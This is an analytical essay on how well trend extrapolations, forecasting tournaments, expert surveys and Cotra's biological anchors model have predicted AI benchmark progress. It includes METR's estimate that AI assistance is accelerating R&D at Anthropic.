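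Time horizons support this explanation. o1-preview's horizon was 22 minutes, only slightly longer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 19 minutes, so the fit did not have to account for a large jump. Epoch dates the bend in time horizons to October 2024, a month after o1-preview's release.

But progress also sped up among models without long reasoning in early 2024, at the start of their 11-point rise to GPT-4.5. Developers may have begun reinforcement learning on programming and other checkable tasks before they trained any model to reason at length, which would fit Claude 3.5 Sonnet's unusual strength at software engineering. Cleaner training data could also explain the speedup. The start of the rise is hard to date, though, because the interval for Claude 3 Opus alone is almost 7 points wide.

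The jump probably explains most of the early date. But it can't explain why other models also improved faster, so reasoning training was most likely the largest of several changes in 2024. The forecasting error is about the same size whether the acceleration had one cause or several.

### Does the acceleration depend on the scale?

Benchmark scores rank models, but it is less clear that they measure how far apart the models are, and any claim that progress accelerated depends on those distances. For example, if each ECI point above 130 is rescaled to 0.54 points, every model keeps its rank and GPT-5 moves from 150 to 141, but the acceleration almost disappears.

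The ECI's spacing comes from its logistic formula, in which equal gains in capability multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by equal amounts. With a slope of 0.1, ten more points multiply the odds by 2.7, which takes a model from 50% to 73%, or from 73% to 88%. Distances on the index are therefore meaningful if the formula has the right shape for every benchmark, but we can't check this for scores near 0% or 100%, where models of very different ability get nearly the same score.

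The choice of benchmarks can also matter. dprkay (2026) suggests in *dprkay's Shortform* that the index may tend to produce straight lines, because people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models and developers train models in response to the benchmarks. If so, the index may hide some changes of pace as well as create others.

Time horizons offer a partial check, since their unit is human working time. Ho and colleagues found that a model's horizon $h$, in minutes, is roughly

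$$h=e^{3.69\,C_m-4.58}$$

A straight line on the index is therefore exponential growth in task length, so the same models can show a steady pace on the index and acceleration when plotted in hours. Under this formula, the two slopes that Ho and colleagues measured, 0.352 and 0.689 units a year, correspond to doubling times of 6.4 and 3.3 months, close to METR's own figures of 7 and 3.6 months. The agreement is only partly independent because the formula was fitted to METR's data, but the speed-up does appear in task length, a unit that no benchmark designer chose.

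Comparing how long two companies took to cover the same range of the index avoids the problem, because a stretched part of the scale would make both look fast there. OpenAI went from 147 to 162 in twelve months, between April 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic covered the same range in eight months, between September 2025 and June 2026. Anthropic would still be faster over this range on any scale that keeps the models in the same order.

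The objection matters less for forecasts than for descriptions. A compressed scale would have made the straight-line forecast of June 2024 correct, but only someone who already knew the results could have chosen that scale. On the scales people used, extending the old line gave dates that were too late.

### A second break, at one company

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up AI development at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. On AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

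That interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that it falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others are. The first explanation would make the true speed-up at Anthropic smaller than 1.9, while the second would have the opposite effect.

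METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and thought that other factors had played a larger part in late 2025. Taken literally, that share implies that without AI help, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. Outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

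Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI assistance the claim requires. Capability depends on training compute and algorithms, and AI assistance speeds up only algorithmic progress. If each had contributed half of the earlier progress, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. Algorithmic progress also depends on experiments, which need compute. In a simple model that gives labour and experiments equal weight, it grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range for this increase in labour is four to nine times. She raises her guess to about ten because the easiest ideas are found first, and notes that Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about twelve times. However, staff estimates of their own productivity are weak evidence. Todd, in *Are the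 last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

Part of the rise could also be a one-time jump. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first of a larger class of models, and Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes how far it moved ahead of the earlier trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone are consistent with Mythos being a jump and the pace otherwise staying the same. He argues that METR's data on unreleased models rule this out, because those models continue along the steeper line. dprkay fitted a jump and a change of slope together and still got a slope 1.6 to 1.7 times the old one.

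The most interesting alternative is that Anthropic's break is the break of 2024, arriving late. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread that began in 2024), observes that the earlier acceleration was really OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no change of pace that year, but sped up about twofold in late 2025. The industry's best score did not speed up twice. Two companies each sped up once, and each in turn held the lead. Epoch's scores from September 2026 fit this account:

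| Company | From | To | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, March 2023 (126.2) | GPT-4o, May 2024 (128.8) | 2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, May 2024 (128.8) | o1, December 2024 (142.7) | 23 |
| OpenAI | o1, December 2024 (142.7) | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 (161.7) | 14 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 (126.5) | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 (146.9) | 13 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 (146.9) | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 (162.5) | 22 |

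These rates depend heavily on the endpoints. No Anthropic model had beaten Fable 5 by mid-August, and extending the last period to that date lowers its rate from 22 to 18. The timing also fits the account poorly, because Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before its pace changed. For the account to hold, large-scale reinforcement learning would have to have arrived later, and developers don't publish how much of it they do.

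Both explanations may be partly right, with heavier reinforcement learning starting the acceleration and AI assistance sustaining it, but they lead to different forecasts. If Anthropic was catching up on a known method, its pace should settle at the new rate. If AI assistance is the main cause, the pace should keep rising as the models improve, and other developers with equally good models should speed up too. In mid-August 2026 the best public score was 162.5, about 2 points below Epoch's trend for reasoning models and inside its 90% band, so the industry had shown no second break by then. METR's data ran two months longer and included unreleased Anthropic models.

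On METR's account, the trend can break without a new paradigm, because developers who work faster on the same methods will also steepen it. On nostalgebraist's account, a break still requires a new method but can come a year after the method appears. Someone forecasting Anthropic's progress in October 2025 who planned to change the slope only when a new kind of training appeared would have kept the old slope on either account.

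## Surveys and tournaments: forecasts scored after the fact

Human forecasters can use evidence that isn't in any trend line yet, but they mostly haven't handled new training methods better than fitted curves do. Since 2021, nearly every group that made numerical forecasts of AI benchmark results has underestimated progress. Some of the largest errors date from 2021 and 2022, before reasoning models existed, and forecasters were making similar errors in 2026. The exception is a survey from the winter of 2024–25, whose median forecast was close to the result on most of its benchmarks, partly by luck.

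### Steinhardt's contest, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks as of June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025, with a $5,000 prize pool for each benchmark. The benchmarks were MATH, MMLU, a test of whether a system still recognises small images after someone has altered them to fool it, and a test of whether it recognises actions in short videos.

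The best score on MATH was then 6.9%, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported that the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results were in the far tail of the predicted distributions. Chinchilla beat their June 2023 forecast for MMLU 15 months early. Progress was somewhat faster than predicted on video and somewhat slower on altered images, but the forecasters had given both outcomes a reasonable chance.

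The MATH record came from Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM trained further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. Minerva wrote out its reasoning, produced many separate solutions to each problem, and submitted the most common final answer. Voting helps because wrong attempts tend to produce different answers. If a model reaches the right answer in 30% of its attempts and no single wrong answer in more than 10%, one attempt will probably fail, but the right answer will almost certainly be the most common among a hundred attempts. Voting can't help when the model keeps making the same mistake.

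Minerva scored 33.6% with a single solution per problem, so voting added about 17 points. Even without voting, the forecast of 12.7% would have been far too low, because training on mathematical text and writing out the reasoning had already raised the score well above it. But voting uses inference-time compute, which therefore added to the forecast's error two years before o1.

Google published Minerva on June 30, 2022, the date the forecast was for. If the forecast had been for a day earlier, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic.

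Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, but this probably explains little of the miss on MATH. Eli Lifland, a participant, thought the result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, which had no such limit. 50.3% was around the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026. Steinhardt had been surprised that the Hypermind forecasters expected more than 50% by 2025.

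In July 2022, knowing Minerva's result, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, found that he had done well. The best MATH score, 69.6%, was at his 41st percentile, and the best MMLU score, 86.4%, was at his 66th. The crowd on Metaculus did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters again missed MMLU badly, with a July 2022 median of about 72.5%. Steinhardt pointed out at the time that just combining the methods of Minerva and Chinchilla would give about 74.2%.

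Steinhardt had published his reasoning, so he could also check whether he had been right about the causes. He had correctly expected larger general models to drive the gains on MMLU. On MATH, he had expected better step-by-step reasoning to help, but mainly through techniques applied when the model answers. The record score instead came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained on the model's own solutions, keeping only those that reached the correct answer. OpenAI did this to make the solutions easier to split into steps, but Steinhardt thought it had probably raised the score as well. Training on solutions selected for correct answers resembles, in a simpler form, the training that DeepSeek later used for R1.

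### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants were 80 superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions) and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear war. They forecast in four stages and could earn rewards for accurate forecasts and for persuading others.

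By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability each group had assigned to what happened on four AI questions. QuALITY is a test of reading long passages, and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading mathematics contest for high-school students.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
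|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level IMO result by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Minerva's MATH score surprised many of the superforecasters. In the opening stage, around July 2022, their 95th percentile for the best score in 2024 was 55%, only five points above what Minerva had just achieved, though they later raised it. The AI experts ended with a median of 80% for 2024. Barnett (2021) had posted a Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, and its result at the end of 2024 was 94.8%, the score OpenAI had reported for o1. The best score in mid-2023 was about 70%, so 80% was a sensible central guess, and the arrival of reasoning models is probably why it was too low in this case.

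The Metaculus crowd's last forecast on that question was 95%, almost exactly right. But forecasters could update their predictions until the question closed, and by then o1's score had been public for months.

These participants overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as they did. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat a rule that extended the current trend, and there was no sign that the group median beat it either.

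### Researchers and the Millennium problems

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. One question is when AI will solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* gives the median answer in 2023 as 27 years, or about 2050.

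AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024, three months after the release of o1-preview, the first public reasoning model. More than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences took part. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts their median for such a problem at about 2054. The release of o1-preview had evidently not made researchers expect the event sooner.

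Twenty-one months later, on September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. Several mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute subject expertise.

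On November 20 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem. He published 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The next day, independent mathematicians confirmed that several checking programs accepted the proof.

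The median forecast of 2054 was 28 years too late. It still leaves some probability for 2026, so it doesn't show that the researchers thought that date impossible. The median also depends on how the answers are analysed. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. Both steps involve choices, but reasonable choices are unlikely to explain an error this large.

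Forecasters who followed AI closely also failed to predict it. Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, gave a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. The 17 people who answered Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) gave a median date of December 2035, but a 26.5% chance that it would happen before 2030. This question is stricter than the researchers', because the AI must work independently and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the proof.

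### The survey that got most of its benchmarks right

Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, report on a survey that the website AI Digest ran between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. The 421 respondents predicted the best scores at the end of 2025 on five benchmarks:

- RE-Bench, seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, scored so that 1 matches an expert's reference solution;
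- SWE-bench Verified, the 500 software problems described earlier;
- Cybench, 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions;
- OSWorld, everyday computer tasks such as updating a spreadsheet;
- FrontierMath, several hundred very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check.

OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, while the survey was open, and the organisers updated some of the starting scores that respondents saw. The table combines the forecasts with the results that Epoch AI published. The last column shows how many of the respondents' optional 80% intervals contained the result.

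| Benchmark | Start, before o3 | Start, after o3 | Median forecast | Result | Intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

On average, 81% of the intervals contained the result, almost exactly as many as should have.

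The respondents had two advantages over earlier groups: they were forecasting only a year ahead, and the shift to reasoning models had already begun. They had seen o1's scores, and many had seen o3's, so they didn't have to guess whether reasoning training would work. Some argued that it suited programming tasks. The respondents were also unusually inclined to expect fast progress. AI Digest had recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

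The accuracy of the combined median forecast for FrontierMath, 40%, owes a lot to luck. Respondents who answered before the o3 announcement gave a median of roughly 11%, about 30 points too low, and those who answered after it gave a median of roughly 51%, about 10 points too high. The early forecasts were out of date before the year they covered began, because o3's reported 24% already exceeded their median.

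A higher starting score could also have improved the Cybench forecast. The organisers gave the best score as 35%, unaware that a US government institute had measured 45% for o1. Respondents expected a gain of 27 points. The same gain from 45% would have made the forecast 72% and halved the error.

The respondents were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. Their median forecast was within a percentage point of the 87% that the formula based on release dates gave in February 2025. o3's score of 71.7% may have misled some of them. It was the best of five attempts, and Binksmith and colleagues did not count it. The highest score they accepted in December was 62%.

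The OSWorld and RE-Bench scores are less reliable than they look. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the starting score and the result come from partly different tests. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems, and nobody had tested some of the strongest models on the benchmark. If one of those models scored higher, the forecast would be too low.

### The expert panel since summer 2025

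In summer 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects forecasts from AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, superforecasters and members of the public. Although reasoning models had been available for almost a year by then, the panel's forecasts of capabilities were still too low.

Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most of the panel predicted lower scores. The best score reached about 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

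The panel also forecast scores on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In November and December 2025, the median expert expected scores of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, five years ahead of that forecast. Todd gives a best score of 53% for the end of 2025.

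A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the benchmark is noisy. It had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost 7 percentage points. The four leading models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. The median forecast of 14% meant solving about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five, which is a clear miss but looks less dramatic than a five-year error.

The forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon are the easiest to diagnose. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that panellists started from a horizon of 1.5 hours on April 20, 2026. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours for the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

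There are 8.4 months between April 20 and the end of December. If the horizon had doubled every seven months, as it had on average since 2019, it would have reached

$$1.5\text{ hours}\times2^{8.4/7}\approx3.4\text{ hours}$$

This matches the median expert's forecast. But METR had published faster rates in January. The rate since 2023, a doubling every 131 days, gives almost 6 hours, and the rate since 2024, a doubling every 89 days, gives about 11 hours. Todd predicted 6 hours. If the usual fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons still holds, METR's 50% horizon of 27 hours in November suggests an 80% horizon of around 5 hours.

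The panel's forecast on the Millennium problems was closer than that of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, though the panel was asked an easier question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives a median probability of 60% that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the problems by 2040. Sarma and colleagues note that the experts disagreed widely. A quarter put the chance at about 81% or more, and another quarter put it at about 30% or less.

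### Why the forecasts were too low

Todd identifies two mistakes in his own forecasts. One was that he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, because in early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend would last. This was a reasonable response to uncertainty, and it would have worked well if progress had slowed. But the error grows each year, because the two exponential trends move further apart. The panel's median forecast for the time horizon showed no visible influence from the new rate.

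His other mistake was to treat equal gains in percentage points as equally hard. A rise from 2% to 4% is about as big an improvement as one from 10% to 20%. Steady improvement multiplies the odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, by a constant factor, as in the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Suppose a model scores 2% on a hard test and its odds of a correct answer double every three months. After three months it scores about 4%. Someone who extends this as a straight line, at two points a quarter, expects 10% after a year and 18% after two, but the model would score 25% and 84%. Near the top of the scale, where the last few points take a long time, extending a straight line gives forecasts that are too high. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey may have made this second error with SWE-bench Verified, as they argued that benchmark scores usually approach the maximum quickly once they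 start to climb.

Some forecasters also made the mistake of judging a benchmark by how hard it looked. Epoch AI read the explanations that a few dozen respondents gave for their Cybench forecasts. Many said the tasks were difficult but didn't extend the trend in scores, and it wasn't clear how they turned that difficulty into a number. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because these might attract regulators' attention.

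When Steinhardt's group released MATH in 2021, at least one person also called it pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do. In the group's tests, scores rose very slowly with model size, which suggested that progress would need new methods. That was correct, but the new methods arrived within 18 months.

Todd made a related error about mathematics research, expecting a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having original ideas. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, predicted in January 2026 that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, she writes that she decided within months that this prediction had failed, but found the case more ambiguous when she checked.

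Forecasters can also react too strongly to a new method. In May 2025, the reviewer at Epoch AI expected the best FrontierMath score to clearly pass 50% by the end of the year. He blamed his overestimate partly on o3's sudden jump from 2% to about 25%. OpenAI had measured the 25% score itself, and o3's highest score in Epoch's tests was about 19%.

### How the choice of questions and people affects the record

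Organisers tend to ask about benchmarks on which AI does badly and developers are trying to raise scores, so a new method has the most room to help. Steinhardt's contest also included a test of recognising altered images, which attracted less effort from the makers of language models, and progress there was slower than forecast. Results can also differ with a broader selection of questions. An Open Philanthropy review of Metaculus forecasts cites a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters tended to expect progress too soon.

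A question such as "When will AI win an IMO gold medal?" can be scored early only if AI wins early. Scoring a tournament after three years therefore counts the events that came surprisingly soon and leaves out those that are running late, because their questions are still open. This bias affects the IMO result in the 2022 tournament and the Millennium result. It doesn't affect the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY questions, which asked for the best score by a fixed date.

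The choice of participants matters too. In December 2024, AI Digest's respondents and the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts had access to the same public evidence. AI Digest's respondents did well, while the researchers were wrong by decades. These results aren't directly comparable, though, because AI Digest's respondents predicted test scores a year ahead and the researchers predicted a historic discovery. Among AI Digest's respondents, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher scores but were no more accurate than the rest, so their enthusiasm alone can't explain the group's good result.

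People who write down a forecast may also differ from those who don't. Based on informal conversations, Steinhardt thought in 2022 that AI researchers were even further off than the Hypermind forecasters. A year later he ranked the AI experts in the tournament above both the superforecasters there and Hypermind's forecasters. He attributed the change partly to who chose to take part and partly to the effort that a formal forecast requires. Some of the best-informed people have to stay out. One participant in both contests withdrew from the MMLU question because he had learned GPT-4's result months before the public.

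Todd compared several groups' forecasts over the 18 months to October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but were still too low. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen. Superforecasters also expected slower progress than experts in the 2022 tournament, but not on every later question. In 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to reach a time horizon of eight hours at 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert's forecast date.

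His verdict on company leaders is weaker evidence, because they seldom give probabilities and their statements are easy to cherry-pick. *2025 in AI predictions* lists several forecasts that were much too high. Elon Musk had said AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and Aidan McLau had given a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem that year. The scenario *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put the actual pace at about 65% of the scenario's, and later at about 75%.

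### Did the misses begin with reasoning models?

The forecasts for MMLU were already proving too low in 2023, mostly because of ordinary pretraining on a larger scale. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in March, less than five months after the tournament closed. By August, more than a year before o1-preview, the Metaculus crowd gave a 50% chance that the best score in 2024 would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile.

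The IMO forecast is a more mixed case. Reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal level in July 2025. But a year earlier, before o1-preview, two other DeepMind systems had come within one point of a gold medal, though they took much longer than the contest allows on some problems. Even without the shift to reasoning models, the superforecasters would probably have been too pessimistic, though AI might not have reached gold by 2025.

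MATH has the longest record and allows a rougher but more direct test. In 2021, Hypermind's forecasters expected scores of 12.7% in 2022 and about 52% in 2025, which implies that the odds of solving a problem would roughly double each year. The table compares this with the actual growth in the odds.

| Period | Best score at start | Best score at end | Growth in odds expected in 2021 | Actual growth in odds |
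|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 to June 2022 | 6.9% | 50.3% | 2.0× | 13.7× |
| June 2022 to June 2023 | 50.3% | 69.6% | 2.0× | 2.3× |
| June 2023 to December 2024 | 69.6% | 94.8% | 2.7× | 8.0× |

Between Minerva and mid-2023, scores rose at nearly the rate the forecasters had expected. The forecasters were wrong in the two periods that ended with a new way of getting models to reason, although some of the growth in the last period probably came before o1. New methods seem to have caused the largest misses on this benchmark, but the biggest jump came from Minerva, which few people would call a paradigm shift.

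A forecaster in 2021 could have allowed for new methods like Minerva's, though nobody could have been expected to name them in advance. When Steinhardt reviewed his 2023 forecast, most of the improvements he had listed had happened, but he had forgotten an important one: larger models would also train on more data. He took this as a reminder to leave room for sources of progress that aren't on the list.

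The panel's 2026 forecast of the time horizon can't be excused in the same way, because reasoning models had been public for 19 months and METR had already published the faster doubling times. Extending the recent trend would have been enough, but the median expert gave a number that fits the older, slower trend.

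## Timeline models and written scenarios: which parts held

Several inputs to Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model were nearly right, including the price of computer hardware, but its median date of around 2050 now looks roughly twenty years too late. Most of the error came from its estimate of how fast algorithms improve, and reasoning models had little to do with it.

Two prominent written scenarios from before September 2024 described AI that thinks for longer before it answers. Their predictions about politics and society were much less reliable.

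### How the biological anchors model works

Cotra asked when a developer would be able to afford to train a "transformative model", meaning one that, once many copies were running, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI explains in a guide to Cotra's forecasting model that the answer depends on how much compute the training would take and how quickly developers' supply of compute grows.

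Nobody knew the first quantity. Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and used it to derive six estimates, or anchors.

- The lifetime anchor is the computation that a brain performs between birth and the age of 32.
- The evolution anchor is the computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode worm.
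- Three neural network anchors assume a model that computes as fast as the brain and has as many parameters as artificial networks of that speed usually have. They differ in how long the model must work, in human terms, before its trainers can tell whether a change has helped: up to 17 minutes, 12 days or 32 years.
- The genome anchor also assumes the brain's speed, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

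She gave each anchor a weight and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were too low.

For the supply of compute, Cotra assumed that hardware prices would halve every 2.5 years until they levelled off, after a millionfold fall. From 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. Multiplying the three gives the yearly growth in effective compute:

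$$\underbrace{1.32}_{\text{hardware}}\times\underbrace{1.41}_{\text{spending}}\times\underbrace{1.32}_{\text{algorithms}}\approx 2.5$$

She expected faster growth before 2025, while companies were still raising their spending from a low level. The model gave a probability of about 8% that a transformative model would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Its median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

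### Which inputs held

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the growth rates assumed by Cotra, and by Tom Davidson in a 2023 extension of her work, with Epoch AI's later estimates. The assumed growth in physical compute below is the assumed total growth divided by the growth from algorithmic progress.

| Growth per year | Assumed | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Physical training compute | about 2.8× | 3.6× |
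| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

Cotra was close on spending and hardware prices, two years before ChatGPT started the boom in data centres. She missed some of the growth in physical compute because she had not allowed for longer training runs. The large error was in algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of 30%. Over five years, the two rates give

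$$1.3^5\approx 3.7\qquad\text{and}\qquad 3.0^5\approx 243$$

Over the same five years, effective compute grows about 600-fold under the model's assumptions and 140,000-fold under the later estimates. By those estimates, developers had about 230 times as much effective compute as the model implied. Algorithms account for a factor of about 65 in that difference, and physical compute for a factor of less than 4.

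Cotra had based her rate mainly on one study of image recognition. The study found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known 2012 system, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. She then slowed the rate, reasoning that researchers can improve a narrow benchmark more easily than a general ability. But even halving every 16 months would have given only a 13-fold gain over five years. Astral Codex Ten's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task, with little left to gain, while efficiency on hard tasks improves much faster.

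Cotra wrote at the time that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of the model. The AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn later objected that the model used single values for such rates where it needed distributions. A wide range for algorithmic progress would have raised the small probability given to early dates and shown how much the result depended on this input.

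To see the effect on dates, suppose that effective compute starts from the roughly $3\times10^{23}$ operations of GPT-3's pretraining in 2020 and grows at a constant rate. It then reaches Cotra's median estimate for each anchor in these years:

| Anchor | Weight | Operations required | At 3.6× a year | At 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | $10^{28}$ | 2028 | 2024 |
| Neural network, short | 15% | $10^{32}$ | 2035 | 2028 |
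| Genome | 10% | $10^{33}$ | 2037 | 2029 |
| Neural network, medium | 30% | $3\times10^{34}$ | 2040 | 2031 |
| Neural network, long | 20% | $10^{37}$ | 2044 | 2033 |
| Evolution | 10% | $10^{41}$ | 2051 | 2037 |

Cotra's own dates were later because she assumed growth would slow after 2025. If growth is 2.5-fold a year from then on, the medium anchor moves from 2040 to 2046, and the limits on spending and hardware delay it further.

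The anchors differ by 13 orders of magnitude, but at the faster growth rate effective compute reaches all of them between 2024 and 2037. The compute requirement, which looked like the model's weakest part and is still the hardest to grade, therefore matters less than the growth rate. On these figures, effective compute has passed only the lifetime anchor, around 2024. That did not produce a transformative model, which fits the low weight Cotra gave that anchor.

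John Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's version of the model moved the date from 2043 to 2030. Faster growth in compute and algorithms alone would have moved it only to late 2034. Crox also raised the estimate of how much AI research existing systems could do.

### Does reasoning training fit?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, had objected that some paradigm shift would make Cotra's calculation irrelevant. He expected an advance too different to describe sensibly as a more efficient use of the same compute. He also thought the date would be earlier than the model's, because researchers facing a thirty-year wait would look for a faster method.

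Early reasoning models had a compute-equivalent gain of about 10 on science and mathematics tests, so they count as a tenfold improvement in algorithms in the timeline model. That equals slightly less than one year of growth when effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, or 1.8 years at the model's rate of 3.6-fold. Astral Codex Ten is right that this is too little to explain an error of about two decades.

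The model still fits poorly in some respects. It accounts for whether a developer can afford to train a system but not for the cost of running it, which longer reasoning greatly increases. A single efficiency multiplier also can't represent a method that helps much more with mathematics than with other work. Reasoning models have also kept improving faster than their predecessors did, so the gain was not a one-time factor of ten.

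Suppose that points on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise with the logarithm of effective compute. Since the spring of 2024 the index has risen 1.85 times as fast as before, so effective compute would have to be growing about 80-fold a year ($10.7^{1.85}$) instead of 10.7-fold. Nobody has measured algorithmic progress close to that rate. Algorithmic progress can account for the new training method only if the term covers every cause of progress other than physical compute, and then forecasters have no independent way to estimate it.

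Yudkowsky expected an earlier date than Cotra did, and so far he looks right, but the reason he gave has not been the main one. Most of the error in Cotra's forecast came from faster progress than she expected on methods she was already considering.

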